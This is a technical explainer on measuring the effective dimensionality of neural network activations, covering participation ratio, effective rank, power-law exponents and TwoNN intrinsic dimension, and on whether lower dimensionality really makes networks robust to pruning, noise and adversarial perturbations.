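# Effective dimensionality of neural network representations, and whether lowering it makes networks robust

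## What is claimed about dimensionality and robustness

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat", by passing numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer consists of units. A unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on the result, called its activation. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are mostly right. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. A hidden layer's representation of an input is the list of activations it produces for that input.

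A layer with 500 units could vary in 500 independent directions, but units in trained networks tend to be correlated, so most of the variation runs along far fewer. Effective dimensionality is the general name for any measure of how many directions the variation spreads over. Some researchers hold that networks with low effective dimensionality are more robust, and that training should therefore lower it.

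### Activations as a cloud of points

When *n* inputs pass through a network, the activations of a hidden layer with *m* units can be written as a table with one row per input and one column per unit. Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues call this table the activation matrix in *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations* (2018). Each row is a point in *m*-dimensional space, so the matrix describes a cloud of *n* points.

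To find the directions in which the cloud is wide, subtract from each column its mean and call the result *A*. The covariance matrix is then

C = AᵀA / n

Statisticians often divide by *n* − 1 instead of *n* when computing the covariance matrix C, but this hardly matters with thousands of inputs. The diagonal of C holds the variance of each unit, and the entry in row *i* and column *j* measures how much units *i* and *j* vary together. For any direction *v* of length 1, the variance of the activations along *v* is vᵀCv. If Cv = λv for some number λ, then *v* is an eigenvector of C, λ is its eigenvalue, and the variance along *v* is λ.

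The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue points in the direction where the cloud is widest. Each later eigenvector points in the widest direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these directions, and the list of eigenvalues in descending order is the eigenspectrum. The lecture notes *Numerical Linear Algebra* (2024) get the same eigenvalues without the covariance matrix, by squaring the singular values of the centred data and dividing by *n* − 1.

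An example with two units and four inputs is enough to show what the eigenvalues measure. In one version below, unit 2 is independent of unit 1, and in the other it is a copy of unit 1.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2, independent | Unit 2, a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If the two units are independent, the four points sit at the corners of a square. The covariance matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and both eigenvalues are 1. If the units are copies of each other, all four points fall on the diagonal line through the square. Every entry of the covariance matrix is 1, and the eigenvalues are 2 (along the line) and 0 (across it). The total variance is 2 in both cases, but it is distributed differently over the two directions. The participation ratio, the most common measure of effective dimensionality,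 is 2 for the independent units and 1 for the copies. If the two units have correlation *r*, the eigenvalues are 1 + *r* and 1 − *r*.

The same example shows why dimensionality might be connected with robustness. If unit 2 is deleted, the independent pair can no longer distinguish input 1 from input 2. The pair of copies loses no information, because unit 1 still carries all of it, but that pair could not distinguish the two inputs even before the deletion. *Improved robustness and functional localization in topographic CNNs through weight similarity* (Truong and Hasson, 2025) describes the same trade-off in the brain, where redundant neurons can compensate for one another but the correlations that make them redundant also limit what the population can represent.

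### Where the idea comes from

The claim descends from the statistical practice of removing noise with PCA, which keeps the first few principal components as signal and treats the rest as noise, as Verbanck (2013) describes in *Regularised PCA to denoise and visualise data*. Tong, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Uniform error bound for PCA matrix denoising*, work out how much this helps. Suppose that each clean data point lies in a flat *r*-dimensional subspace of a *d*-dimensional space, and that the added noise has variance σ² in every direction. The expected squared length of the noise is dσ². Projecting the noisy point onto the subspace leaves the clean part unchanged, because it already lies there, and keeps only the noise components inside the subspace, which have expected squared length rσ². If *d* is 1,000 and *r* is 10, the projection reduces the expected squared length of the noise by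 99%.

In practice the subspace is unknown, so the algorithm estimates it from the noisy data. Tong and colleagues prove a guarantee for this version that requires each of the *r* signal directions to have enough variance to stand out from the noise. The procedure can lose a useful direction if its variance is low.

Sanyal and colleagues apply the idea to neural networks. They reason that dimensionality reduction removes noise while preserving what a classifier needs, so a network with low-dimensional representations should be more robust too. This is a reasonable motivation but an incomplete argument, because PCA denoising projects the noisy vector. A network that has learned to place its clean activations along ten directions performs no such projection unless its weights also suppress the other directions when noise arrives. In Sanyal and colleagues' method, the low-rank matrix that draws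 activations into a subspace sits on a side branch that the network does not use to make predictions. Image noise also need not be spread evenly over all directions when it reaches a hidden layer, since the earlier layers have already stretched and bent it. And an adversary can choose a disturbance that moves the representation within the ten directions, which even a perfect projection would not remove.

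Neuroscience is a second source of these claims, but its arguments conflict. In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) describe a trade-off in which a population of neurons should spread its responses over many uncorrelated dimensions for efficiency, but use fewer dimensions and let the neurons' responses overlap for robustness. They also give a mathematical argument against too many dimensions. If the eigenvalues fall off too slowly, the code cannot be smooth, and tiny changes in the stimulus can dominate the activity. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* summarises a related view that the visual cortex reduces dimensionality from stage to stage to reach stable representations.

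The case for high dimensionality is that it increases what later neurons can compute from a representation. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), in *Why neurons mix*, argue that neurons which respond to mixtures of variables produce high-dimensional representations, from which a simple linear readout can generate a huge number of different responses. A linear readout compares a weighted sum of the neurons' activities with a threshold, so it divides the space of activities with a flat plane. If three inputs lie on a straight line in that space, no plane can separate the middle one from the two outer ones. Adding a neuron that fires only for the middle input moves that point off the line, and a plane can then separate it from the others.

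Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, frame the question as a trade-off between the robustness of low-dimensional codes and the expressivity of high-dimensional ones. But high-dimensional codes may be robust too. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* links mixed codes to reliability as well as flexibility. Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, analyse Fisher information, a measure of how precisely a response pins down the stimulus, and conclude that high-dimensional population codes tolerate noise far better than neuroscientists had supposed. The neuroscience therefore gives a reason to test the claim about artificial networks, but little reason to assume the answer.

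### Kinds of damage, and how to score them

A regulariser is anything added to training that favours some solutions over others. Often it is a penalty. Training makes a number called the loss as small as it can, and with a penalty the loss becomes

loss = task error + β × penalty

where β sets the strength. Random noise during training can also act as a regulariser. So can a topographic penalty, which places units on a grid and rewards neighbours for being similar. To see what a regulariser does, experimenters compare the network with a control model: the same network, trained in the same way, without the regulariser.

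A claim that a network is robust should specify what it is robust to. Pruning, for example, sets weights to zero or removes whole units. The experimenter may choose what to prune at random or start with the smallest weights, and a network can be robust to one procedure but not the other.

Changes to the input, which leave the network itself intact, can be random or adversarial. Random changes include white noise, which adds an independent random value to each pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. An adversarial perturbation is a small change chosen to make the network err, usually under a limit such as changing each pixel by at most 8 steps on a 255-step scale. Random noise mostly misses the directions in which a network is fragile, while an adversary looks for them, so robustness to one kind of change is weak evidence of robustness to the other.

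Weight noise adds random numbers to the trained weights, and its effect depends on how large those numbers are relative to the weights. Noise of size 0.1 is trivial for weights of around 1 but ruinous for weights of around 0.05. *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025) usefully marks the standard deviation of the weights on the noise axis of its noise-injection plots for comparison.

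For all of these, robustness is usually scored from a curve of test accuracy against the amount of damage. Two common scores are the accuracy after damage and the drop from the undamaged network's accuracy, which Truong and Hasson use for weight noise. The two scores can rank the same networks differently.

Suppose network A has 95% accuracy when undamaged and network B has 85%. After both lose a fifth of their units, A scores 80% and B scores 78%. A is better if we compare accuracy after damage, but B is better if we compare the drop in accuracy, which is 7 points for B and 15 for A. B also keeps a larger proportion of its original accuracy, about 92% compared with about 84% for A, but a user who needs correct answers should still pick A. Heavier damage might reduce A to 50% and B to 60%, making B better on both measures.

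The drop in accuracy can also mislead when networks differ in clean accuracy. A network that guesses at random on a ten-class task scores about 10% both before and after damage, so its drop is about zero. A regulariser that lowers clean accuracy can therefore appear to improve robustness only because the network had less accuracy to lose. It is best to compare networks with equal clean accuracy. If that isn't possible, a study should report clean accuracy alongside accuracy at several levels of damage. Sanyal and colleagues also measure how large a perturbation must be before a network misclassifies a fixed share of the images.

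### Three steps, and the evidence each one needs

Spelled out, the claim about dimensionality and robustness has three steps:

1. A regulariser lowers the effective dimensionality of a network's representation.
2. The regularised network withstands damage better than the control model.
3. It withstands damage better *because* its dimensionality is lower.

Testing step 1 requires measuring the eigenspectrum of the same layer, on the same inputs, in the regularised network and the control. The penalty's formula can't replace this measurement, because training also minimises the task error, which may outweigh the penalty. Elmoznino and Bonner warn that architecture alone can shift effective dimensionality, so comparing networks of different designs provides little evidence of the penalty's effect.

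A fair comparison in step 2 requires applying the same damage to both networks, taking clean accuracy into account, and repeating the test enough times to rule out luck. Truong and Hasson, for instance, trained ten networks from different random starting points at each of six strengths of each penalty, along with ten control models, and repeated their weight-noise tests 100 times.

Most of the problems are in step 3, which does not follow from the first two steps. In their introduction, Truong and Hasson note that topographic constraints reduce effective dimensionality and improve robustness to pruning, and they take this to suggest that the networks focus on more informative features. They cite three papers for the lower dimensionality and a fourth for the robustness to pruning, so all four papers could be right even if the two effects are unrelated.

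A regulariser never changes only one thing, so a gain in robustness may not come from lower dimensionality. Suppose a penalty shrinks the weights. A small disturbance of the input then causes a smaller disturbance of the activations, which may be enough to make the network robust to noise. Smaller weights may also let minor directions in the representation fade away, which lowers the effective dimensionality. Steps 1 and 2 would then both hold, yet lowering the dimensionality by another route would not improve robustness. Plotting robustness against dimensionality at many penalty strengths would not reveal this, because both would still depend on the size of the weights.

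There is also a simple argument that low effective dimensionality cannot by itself make a network robust. Suppose a network has two independent units, each with variance 1, that use the common ReLU function, which passes positive values on and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying unit 1's incoming weights and constant term by 10, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10, leaves the network's output unchanged for every input, disturbed or not. Removing either unit also has the same effect as before. Yet the eigenvalues go from 1 and 1 to 100 and 1, and the participation ratio falls from 2 to about 1.02. Elmoznino and Bonner make the general point that normalisation can arbitrarily rescale the variance of any dimension.

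A defender of step 3 can fairly reply that regularisers do not do this, and that the claim is about networks that have actually stopped encoding some features of the input. That claim is better but harder to test, because a low participation ratio is no longer enough to show that a network has stopped encoding any features.

One way to test step 3 is to reach the same dimensionality by a different method. Sanyal and colleagues compare their penalty with a bottleneck, an extra layer whose weight matrix cannot exceed a set rank, placed at the same position and under the same rank limit. If low dimensionality is what protects a network, the two should protect it about equally. The comparison is imperfect because a bottleneck multiplies the training signals that pass back through it, while the penalty only adds to them, so the two networks may learn different things for reasons unrelated to dimensionality.

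*On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (Nassar, Sokol and colleagues, 2020) intervenes on the eigenspectrum directly, by penalising a layer when its eigenvalues stray from a target curve. The experimenter can then choose the shape of the spectrum and measure robustness, which is much closer to what step 3 requires. Training can still reach the target only by changing the weights, so one would also want to check the size of the weights and the network's sensitivity to its input. A complementary test would keep the regulariser and add a term that restores the original dimensionality. If the network stayed robust, the change in dimensionality was not the source of its robustness.

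Whether lower dimensionality makes a network robust may also depend on the kind of damage. Redundant units could protect a network against pruning but not against an adversary, who can shift all the copies in the same direction at once.

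## How effective dimensionality is measured

The eigenspectrum of a layer with 500 units has 500 numbers, which a measure of effective dimensionality reduces to one. Del Giudice (2020), in a tutorial on such measures, describes the result as the equivalent number of uncorrelated dimensions with equal variance. It need not be a whole number. For *m* units, it ranges from 1, when all the variance lies along one direction, to *m*, when every direction has the same variance. Most of the formulas agree at these extremes, but in between they can differ by a factor of 40.

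### Formulas based on the eigenspectrum

Write λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λₘ for the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, and pᵢ for the share of the total variance along direction *i*, which is λᵢ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. The participation ratio is

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ² = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

If *D* eigenvalues equal *c* and the rest are zero, the numerator is D²c² and the denominator is Dc², so the participation ratio is *D*. *Statistics of correlations in nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2025) motivates the definition by noting that *D* similar eigenvalues much larger than the rest give a value of about *D*. The rank of the covariance matrix, which counts the nonzero eigenvalues, is also *D* in the exact case. But *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) points out that one additional tiny eigenvalue raises the rank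 by 1 and hardly changes the participation ratio. Real activations nearly always have some variance in every direction, so the rank is useless for describing them.

The participation ratio also takes little computation, because it can be calculated without finding the individual eigenvalues. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the covariance matrix's diagonal entries, and the sum of their squares equals the sum of the squares of all the matrix's entries.

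Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a different measure, based on Shannon entropy. Applied to the eigenvalues, it is

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The sum in the brackets, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares, which is larger when the variance is spread more evenly. For *D* equal shares, the entropy is ln *D*, so its exponential is *D*.

The stable rank compares the total variance with the variance along the widest direction:

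stable rank = Σ λᵢ / λ₁

The last common measure is the number of principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance. This is the smallest *k* for which the *k* largest eigenvalues add up to at least 90% of the total. Some studies use 95% or 99% instead.

### Why the formulas disagree

If a layer has 100 units and its covariance matrix has one eigenvalue of 100 and 99 eigenvalues of 1, the total variance is 199 and the squared eigenvalues sum to 10,000 + 99 = 10,099.

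| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 199 / 100 | 2.0 |
| Participation ratio | 199² / 10,099 | 3.9 |
| Effective rank (on eigenvalues) | exp(2.98) | 19.7 |
| Components for 90% of variance | 1 large + 80 small | 81 |

All of these values are correct. They differ because the formulas give different weight to the small directions, which together hold 49.7% of the variance, while the large direction holds 50.3%. The participation ratio squares the eigenvalues, so the large one makes up 99% of its denominator and the other ninety-nine have little effect on the result. The entropy gives the small ones much more weight. The 90% count has to include eighty of them, because each adds only about half a percent of the variance.

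Three of the four measures belong to one family. *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) describes effective ranks based on Hill numbers, which ecologists use to count species, and which have the form

N(s) = (Σ pᵢˢ)^(1/(1−s))

The order *s* sets how much small shares matter. As *s* approaches 0, N(s) approaches the ordinary rank, which counts all nonzero shares equally. As *s* approaches 1, N(s) approaches the effective rank. At *s* = 2, N(s) is the participation ratio, which *InTrain* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes as the exponential of an entropy of order 2. As *s* grows without limit, only the largest share counts, and N(s) approaches 1/p₁, the stable rank. N(s) never rises as *s* increases, so for any spectrum the stable rank is at most the participation ratio, which is at most the effective rank. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear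 recurrent neural networks* (2024) derives the second inequality and concludes that the participation ratio and the effective rank characterise dimensionality similarly.

That conclusion is unreliable when comparing two networks, because the two measures can rank them differently. Suppose the regularised network has the spectrum above and its control model has ten equal eigenvalues and no others. The control scores 10 on both measures. The regularised network has a lower participation ratio (3.9) but a higher effective rank (19.7), so whether the regulariser lowered dimensionality depends on which measure is used.

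Choosing a variance threshold can be just as arbitrary. In the worked spectrum, one component is enough to reach 50% of the variance, but reaching 90% takes 81. Chun and colleagues cite earlier work which found that, in typical data, if the participation ratio is N, the first N directions hold 70–80% of the variance. In the worked spectrum the participation ratio is about four, and the first four directions hold only 52%.

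The effective rank is also ambiguous because papers apply the same entropy formula to different quantities. *OpticalRec* (2026) uses the singular values of a data matrix, whereas *It's the Geometry, Not the Model* (2026) centres the data and uses the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. These eigenvalues are proportional to the squares of the centred data's singular values, so the singular values give more even shares. In the worked spectrum, the singular values are proportional to 10 and ninety-nine ones, and the effective rank is about 88 when computed from them but 19.7 when computed from the eigenvalues. A reported effective rank of 88 could therefore mean that nearly half of a layer's variance is spread over the small directions, if it was computed from singular values, or nearly all of it, if it was computed from eigenvalues.

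### The power-law exponent

In many layers and brain areas the eigenvalues fall off smoothly, with no gap between large and small ones, so researchers often describe the spectrum by how fast it falls. If the *n*-th eigenvalue is proportional to n^(−α), plotting the logarithm of the eigenvalue against the logarithm of *n* gives a straight line with slope −α. A larger exponent α means a steeper fall and fewer effective dimensions. Stringer and colleagues' argument about smooth neural codes concerns this exponent.

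For 1,000 eigenvalues that follow such a law exactly, the exponent fixes all the other measures:

| Spectrum | Stable rank | Participation ratio | Effective rank (on eigenvalues) | Components for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (α = 0) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 |
| α = 1 | 7.5 | 34 | 180 | 473 |
| α = 2 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 6 |

The relation also depends on the number of units. With α = 1, going from 1,000 eigenvalues to 10,000 raises the participation ratio from 34 to 58. With α = 2, the participation ratio stays at 2.5 because the added eigenvalues are too small to affect it noticeably. Two layers of different widths can therefore have the same exponent but different participation ratios.

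The exponent is also the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Measured spectra follow a straight line only over part of their range. The first few eigenvalues often lie off the line, and the last ones are mostly sampling error. The experimenter has to choose where the fitted range begins and ends, and α depends on that choice. Some spectra, such as the one with a single eigenvalue of 100, have no meaningful exponent.

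### Intrinsic dimension from nearest neighbours

The measures so far count the straight directions in which activations vary. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the surface on which the activations lie, which may be curved. A circle in a plane has variance in two directions, but a single angle locates any point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is 1. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) attributes interest in intrinsic dimension to the widespread hypothesis that image and text data lie on or near surfaces of far lower dimension than the space around them.

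Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, introduced the estimator that appears most often in work on neural networks. They called it TwoNN, because it uses only the two nearest neighbours of each point. It works as follows:

1. For every point, find the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and the distance r₂ to its second-nearest.
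2. Compute the ratio μ = r₂/r₁, which is at least 1.
3. Sort the *N* ratios in ascending order, and give the *i*-th one the value F = i/N, the share of ratios that are no larger.
4. Plot −ln(1 − F) against ln μ and fit a straight line through the origin. Its slope is the estimated dimension.

The slope equals the dimension because of how volume grows with radius. A ball centred on one point and reaching exactly to its second neighbour contains only one other point, the nearest neighbour. If the points have the same density throughout the ball, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in it. The chance that it lies within r₂/μ of the centre is then the share of the ball's volume taken up by a smaller ball of that radius. In *d* dimensions volume grows as the radius to the power *d*, so this share is μ^(−d). A proportion μ^(−d) of the ratios should therefore exceed μ, so 1 − F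 = μ^(−d), and taking logarithms gives −ln(1 − F) = *d* ln μ.

By this formula, half of the ratios should exceed 2^(1/d), which is 2 in one dimension, 1.41 in two and 1.07 in ten. The estimator therefore has to tell high dimensions apart by small differences between ratios close to 1. The largest ratio has F = 1, which makes the logarithm infinite, and a few unusually large ratios can tilt the fitted line. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Neural Network Ensembles* notes that the inventors of TwoNN suggested discarding the largest ratios.

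Plotting the points also shows whether they fall on a straight line. In *The intrinsic dimension of protein sequence evolution*, they formed a curve because the distance between two protein sequences could not exceed 1. Software will still return a slope for such a plot, even though no single slope describes it.

Estimates for trained networks tend to be far below the number of units. *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations* (Gong, Boddeti and Jain, 2018) estimated an intrinsic dimension of 19 for a 512-unit image representation from a ResNet, a common type of image network. The researchers then trained a second network to compress the 512 activations into 19 numbers. Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-100 photographs was 77.0% with the 19 numbers and 83.4% with all 512 activations. The 19 numbers kept most of the useful information, but either the compression was imperfect or the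 estimate was too low for this purpose.

### A curve, a very large unit and a rotation

Linear measures and intrinsic dimension can differ greatly. Suppose the input is a single angle θ, and a layer has 100 units that compute cos kθ and sin kθ for k from 1 to 50. If all angles are equally likely, every unit has variance 1/2 and no two units are correlated, so all 100 eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are equal and the participation ratio is 100. But the activations form a closed loop, which has an intrinsic dimension of 1.

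Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. A linear readout, such as the final layer of a classifier, can use 100 independent directions, even though only the angle varies in the input. TwoNN gives an estimate of 1 only when there are enough inputs to trace the loop. With a few dozen angles, a point's nearest neighbours often lie on unrelated stretches of the loop, and the estimate is much higher, as it would be for a scattered cloud of points.

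A unit with very large variance can hide many others from these measures, as in the earlier example where one of two ReLU units was rescaled. If 99 independent units have variance 1 and the hundredth has variance 10,000, the participation ratio is 1.02, the stable rank is 1.01, the effective rank is 1.1, and one component accounts for more than 90% of the variance. Without the large unit, the participation ratio would be 99. Intrinsic-dimension estimates have the same problem. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) points out that multiplying one coordinate by a large enough factor reduces the measured value to 1.

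Some researchers divide each unit's activations by their standard deviation before computing the eigenvalues, so that all units have variance 1. In this example, the participation ratio then becomes 100. This scaling can also give misleading results, because it gives a nearly silent unit that carries only noise the same weight as one that carries the signal.

By contrast, the overall size of the activations doesn't affect any of these measures, because doubling every activation multiplies all the eigenvalues by four and leaves their proportions unchanged. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found an example of this when they collected metaphors on twelve topics from 15 language models and turned each response into a vector. The responses about time were among the most tightly clustered, but time was one of the two most diverse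 topics by effective rank and participation ratio, because the small scatter that remained pointed in many directions. A regulariser that shrinks all the activations equally therefore won't change the effective dimensionality, even if the network becomes much less sensitive.

Rotating the axes does not change the linear measures. If *Q* is a rotation matrix, replacing the centred activations *A* with *AQ* turns the covariance matrix *C* into *Q*ᵀ*CQ*, which has the same eigenvalues. Rotation also preserves the distances between points, so TwoNN gives the same estimate.

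Measures computed from the eigenspectrum do not change when a representation is rotated, which matters for robustness because the effect of some kinds of damage depends on the axes. Consider a layer of 100 units that represents a single variable. The variable could be carried by one unit alone or, after a rotation, by all 100 units in equal shares. Both versions have the same eigenspectrum, so any measure computed from it is the same for both, including the participation ratio, which is 1. Removing one unit at random destroys the first representation with probability 1/100, but always removes 1% of the variance from the second. Standardising the units does not solve the problem, because although the result then depends on the axes, it reflects correlations between units rather than the effect of losing one.

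### Other quantities with similar names

A low-dimensional representation is different from a low-rank weight matrix. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) studies several effective ranks computed from the singular values of weight matrices, which describe a network's connections. Activations depend on both the connections and the inputs. If a layer computes y = Wx, the covariance of its outputs is W Cₓ Wᵀ, where Cₓ is the covariance of its inputs. When W is the identity matrix, it has full rank, but if the inputs vary along only one direction, so do the outputs.

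In a linear layer, the rank of the weight matrix W limits the number of directions in the output. A nonlinearity removes this limit. For example, if every unit receives the same number *x* but applies the ReLU at a different threshold, the weight matrix has rank 1. The activations still trace a bent line that spans many linear directions.

Ratzon and Barak (2025), in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, apply the participation ratio both to hidden activations and to the matrix of coefficients that a least-squares regression would fit to the same task. For the matrix, they use the singular values without squaring them, which gives a higher result than squaring them would. Readers comparing such numbers have to check both the object measured and the formula used.

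Some literature uses "effective dimensionality" for the effective number of parameters. This quantity comes from the Hessian, the matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves when the weights change. If its eigenvalues are h₁, h₂ and so on, the effective number of parameters is

Σ hᵢ / (hᵢ + z)

where *z* is a constant that sets what counts as sharp. A direction in which the loss curves much more sharply than *z* contributes nearly 1, and a flat direction contributes nearly 0. The sum counts the directions in the space of weights that the training data have pinned down. Activations do not appear in it, and a network can have many such directions and still produce a low-dimensional representation.

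### Errors from too few inputs and from noise

Experimenters estimate the covariance matrix from a limited set of inputs, which usually makes the participation ratio too low. One reason is that, after centring, *P* points span at most *P* − 1 directions, so 50 images can never give a participation ratio above 49. The estimate also tends to be too low when it is well below this limit.

Chun and colleagues trace the error to pairs of inputs that are not really pairs. For two inputs *x* and *y*, let k(x, y) be the average, over all units, of the product of their centred activations. The participation ratio can take the form

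PR = (average of k(x, x))² / average of k(x, y)²

where the second average runs over pairs of inputs drawn independently. In a sample of *P* inputs, the usual calculation averages over all P² pairs, including the *P* pairs that match an input with itself. In a high-dimensional representation two different inputs tend to have a small k(x, y), while k(x, x) is always large. The self-pairs therefore inflate the denominator.

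The size of the error follows in two steps. Suppose k(x, x) has about the same value κ for every input. The self-pairs make up 1/P of all pairs and contribute κ²/P to the denominator. The remaining pairs contribute about κ²/PR, as they should. Dividing by κ² gives 1/P + 1/PR. If the experimenter also observes only *Q* units from a much larger population, as in brain recordings, the same argument about pairs of units adds 1/Q:

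1/PR(measured) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/PR(true)

The formula holds when *P*, *Q* and the true value are large and when all inputs and all units have activations of similar overall size. Chun and colleagues' fuller analysis implies a larger error if some inputs evoke much stronger activations than others. The 1/Q term drops out when the experimenter records every unit, which is possible in an artificial network.

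Suppose the true participation ratios of a regularised network and its control are 20 and 200. With 100 inputs, the measured values are about 17 and 67, so a tenfold difference appears fourfold. Measuring both networks on the same inputs preserves their order, but using different numbers of inputs can reverse it. For example, a network with a true value of 60 measures about 27 on 50 inputs, while a network with a true value of 30 measures about 29 on 1,000. Even with ten times as many inputs as true dimensions, the measured value is about 9% too low.

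The corrected estimator of Chun and colleagues averages only over combinations of different inputs, and of different units if the units are also a sample. Subtracting the mean activation introduces terms that involve four different inputs, so the method requires at least four. The numerator and denominator are then each correct on average, but their ratio still has a small bias because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages.

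On synthetic data whose true dimensionality was known, the corrected estimator recovered it over a wide range of sample sizes. The true value is unknown for real data, so Chun and colleagues took subsamples and measured how quickly each estimator approached its value for the full data set. They used four sets of brain recordings made while mice, macaques or people viewed natural images. In all four, the corrected estimator depended least on the number of images and neurons. This is good evidence that it removes the dependence on sample size. The tests provide less evidence about whether the full set of images represents everything the animal might see, and no correction can fix an unrepresentative set.

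They also tested Llama 3, a large language model, on 483 sentences in each of nine languages, recording 4,096 activations per layer for the last token (word or piece of a word) of each sentence. With 48 sentences, the uncorrected participation ratio was much too low in every layer. It still followed the overall pattern, rising towards the middle layers and then falling, but the corrected values showed finer differences between layers. Correcting only for the sampling of units barely helped, as expected when all the units have been recorded.

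Noise raises the measured value, while a limited sample lowers it. Suppose a representation has ten directions with variance 1, and noise adds a variance of 0.05 in each of 1,000 directions. The eigenvalues become ten of 1.05 and 990 of 0.05, and the participation ratio rises from 10 to 267. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a paper on the inner workings of language models, encounters both errors when it measures the representation of a word averaged over contexts, because variation between contexts acts as noise and the sample is limited. The amount of this noise also differs between models, so it can distort comparisons between them.

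The paper corrects for this by splitting the contexts into two halves and computing the covariance between them, which averages out noise that is independent in each half. Chun and colleagues do much the same with two recordings of the same neurons and stimuli. An ordinary artificial network needs no such correction because it gives identical activations every time it receives the same input, provided the experimenter switches off any random noise used in training.

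TwoNN is also sensitive to noise, because small disturbances matter most to the distance to the nearest neighbour. In a simulation with a signal about three times as large as the noise, Chun and colleagues found that TwoNN greatly overestimated the true dimension, while their corrected participation ratio approached it when applied to ever smaller neighbourhoods. Facco and colleagues suggest a check that needs less computation, which is to repeat the TwoNN estimate on random subsamples of different sizes. Points in smaller subsamples lie further apart, so noise affects their distances less. An estimate that stays level over a range of sizes is more likely to describe the surface than the noise.

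Errors of this sort appear in published results. A layer computes its activations from the previous layer's, and an ordinary network layer cannot turn a surface of dimension 10 into one of dimension 20. Yet Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2022), in *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations*, report that TwoNN estimates in image classifiers follow the familiar pattern of rising and then falling with depth. They attribute the rise to errors in the estimator and argue that comparisons between networks remain useful. Their argument is plausible if the errors are similar in both networks, but a regulariser can change the noise, the curvature and the density of the points, all of which cause these errors.

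### Choices that change the value

The experimenter first has to choose which activations go into the table, and this choice can affect the measured dimensionality as much as the formula does.

Measuring effective dimensionality starts with choosing which layer or layers to measure. Brown and colleagues distinguish the intrinsic dimension of the last hidden layer from the peak over all layers. In their ResNet-18 image classifiers, the peak always came after the first block of layers, far from the output. A single value for a whole network is meaningless without the layer it came from or the method used to combine several layers.

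The measured dimensionality also depends on the choice of inputs. If a classifier maps the images from each of ten classes to a tight cluster, the variance across all images is mostly variance between the ten cluster centres. Ten centred points span at most nine directions, so the participation ratio will be at most about nine, however many units the layer has. Activations within a single class may spread over far more directions, but their variance is small and adds little to the total.

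Centring subtracts the average activation, and omitting it can greatly change the result. For example, 100 independent units with variance 1 have a participation ratio of 100 with centring. If each unit also has a mean of 1, which is realistic for units that cannot be negative, then without centring the shared mean raises one eigenvalue to 101 while the other ninety-nine stay at 1, and the participation ratio falls to 3.9. Subtracting each unit's mean over the inputs gives what Chun and colleagues call task dimensionality, while subtracting each input's mean over the units gives what they call neuron dimensionality. The two are generally unequal. The usual covariance matrix of a layer's activations corresponds to task dimensionality.

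A ReLU can raise or lower the participation ratio. Suppose one unit's weighted sum is *x* and another's is −*x*, where *x* follows a standard normal distribution. Before the ReLU, the two units are perfect opposites, so the participation ratio is 1. Afterward, one unit responds only to positive *x* and the other only to negative *x*, and the ratio rises to about 1.6. The ReLU lowers dimensionality if it sets units to zero that would otherwise have varied independently.

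Convolutional layers apply the same small set of filters at every position in an image, so each filter, or channel, produces a grid of values. The experimenter must also decide how to treat the positions in this grid. With 64 images, 64 channels and an 8 × 8 grid, treating each image as one sample gives a table of 64 rows and 4,096 columns, and the participation ratio cannot exceed 63. Zhou and colleagues instead treat every position as a separate sample, which gives 4,096 rows and 64 columns, and a maximum of 64. Although the two maximums are almost equal, the first measurement reflects where features appear in the image, while the second reflects only which channels respond together. A third option is to average each channel over all positions. Brown and colleagues' last-layer measurement does this because it is taken after the network's own average-pooling step.

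Treating positions as samples does not solve the problem of having too few images. Neighbouring positions in an image are similar, so 4,096 positions contain less information than 4,096 independent inputs would. The term 1/P in the error formula should therefore be larger than 1/4,096. Leaving out self-pairs does not fully correct this, because different positions in the same image are also related. Leaving out all pairs from the same image would be safer.

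### What a paper should report

Two participation ratios can be compared only if each paper states the layer, whether the activations were taken before or after the nonlinearity, how image positions were handled, and whether the units were centred or standardised. Each paper also needs to give the number and kind of inputs and any correction for sample size. For an effective rank, a paper needs to say whether it uses eigenvalues or singular values. For a power-law exponent, it needs to give the fitted range, and for a TwoNN estimate, the fraction of ratios discarded and the results on subsamples.

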